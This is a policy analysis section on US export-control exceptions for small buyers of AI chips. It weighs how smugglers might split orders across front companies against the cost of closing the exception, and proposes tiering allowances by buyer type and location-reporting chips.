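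### Split orders and front companies

The main objection to sparing small buyers, raised by Anthropic, is that smugglers can pose as them. A smuggler who wants 17,000 H100s can set up ten companies and have each order 1,700. BIS's exception dealt with orders split among sellers and among the known subsidiaries of one group, but it depended on buyers' own statements about who owned them.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. Two front companies could have bought that many under the small-order exception by ordering in December and again in January.

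The small-order exception would have been of little use to anyone operating on Megaspeed's scale. BIS added three companies in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The group's reported deals with NVIDIA were worth $12 billion, which would have bought 400,000 chips at $30,000 each. Buying that many through the exception in one year would have taken about 235 front companies, each with a convincing owner, address and bank account.

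A small-order exception would therefore mostly help mid-sized smugglers, who deal in thousands of chips. How much that matters depends on how many of them would use it. If 100 buyers took the full allowance in a year and one in 20 was a front, about 8,500 H100s would be diverted. That is a real loss, but small compared with the number of H200s that US licences reportedly allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy. If the exception proved easy to abuse, though, the share of fronts would rise, because smugglers would keep registering companies until BIS noticed.

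Closing the exception would not keep much capacity from misuse either. Mustaffa reported that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a full allowance of 1,700 draws about 2.5 megawatts. A hundred such buyers would use about 1 per cent of the Malaysian total, so BIS could exempt them and still examine nearly all the capacity in the country.

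The known cases do not show that small users are safer than large ones. They involved large amounts, but investigators look for large amounts, and a company that quietly resold 60 chips might never attract attention. BIS has so few officers abroad that it would probably miss most diversion on that scale.

Size is a poor guide to risk partly because it can refer to either a company or its purchases. The Houston business had one owner but bought thousands of chips. A limit on purchases would have stopped it from buying them all in its own name, while a rule for companies with few employees would have allowed it to.

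A buyer's intended use of the chips is a better guide to risk than its number of employees. A university has a building, a published research record and students who would notice if the cluster disappeared, while a six-month-old trading company that resells everything it buys has none of these. BIS could give the full allowance to buyers that will run the chips themselves and have existed for several years, and start new companies at 200 H100s, the level that already triggered an advance notice. This would be hard on honest start-ups, but they could earn the full allowance sooner by buying chips that report their location, which would give BIS evidence that doesn't depend on a track record.
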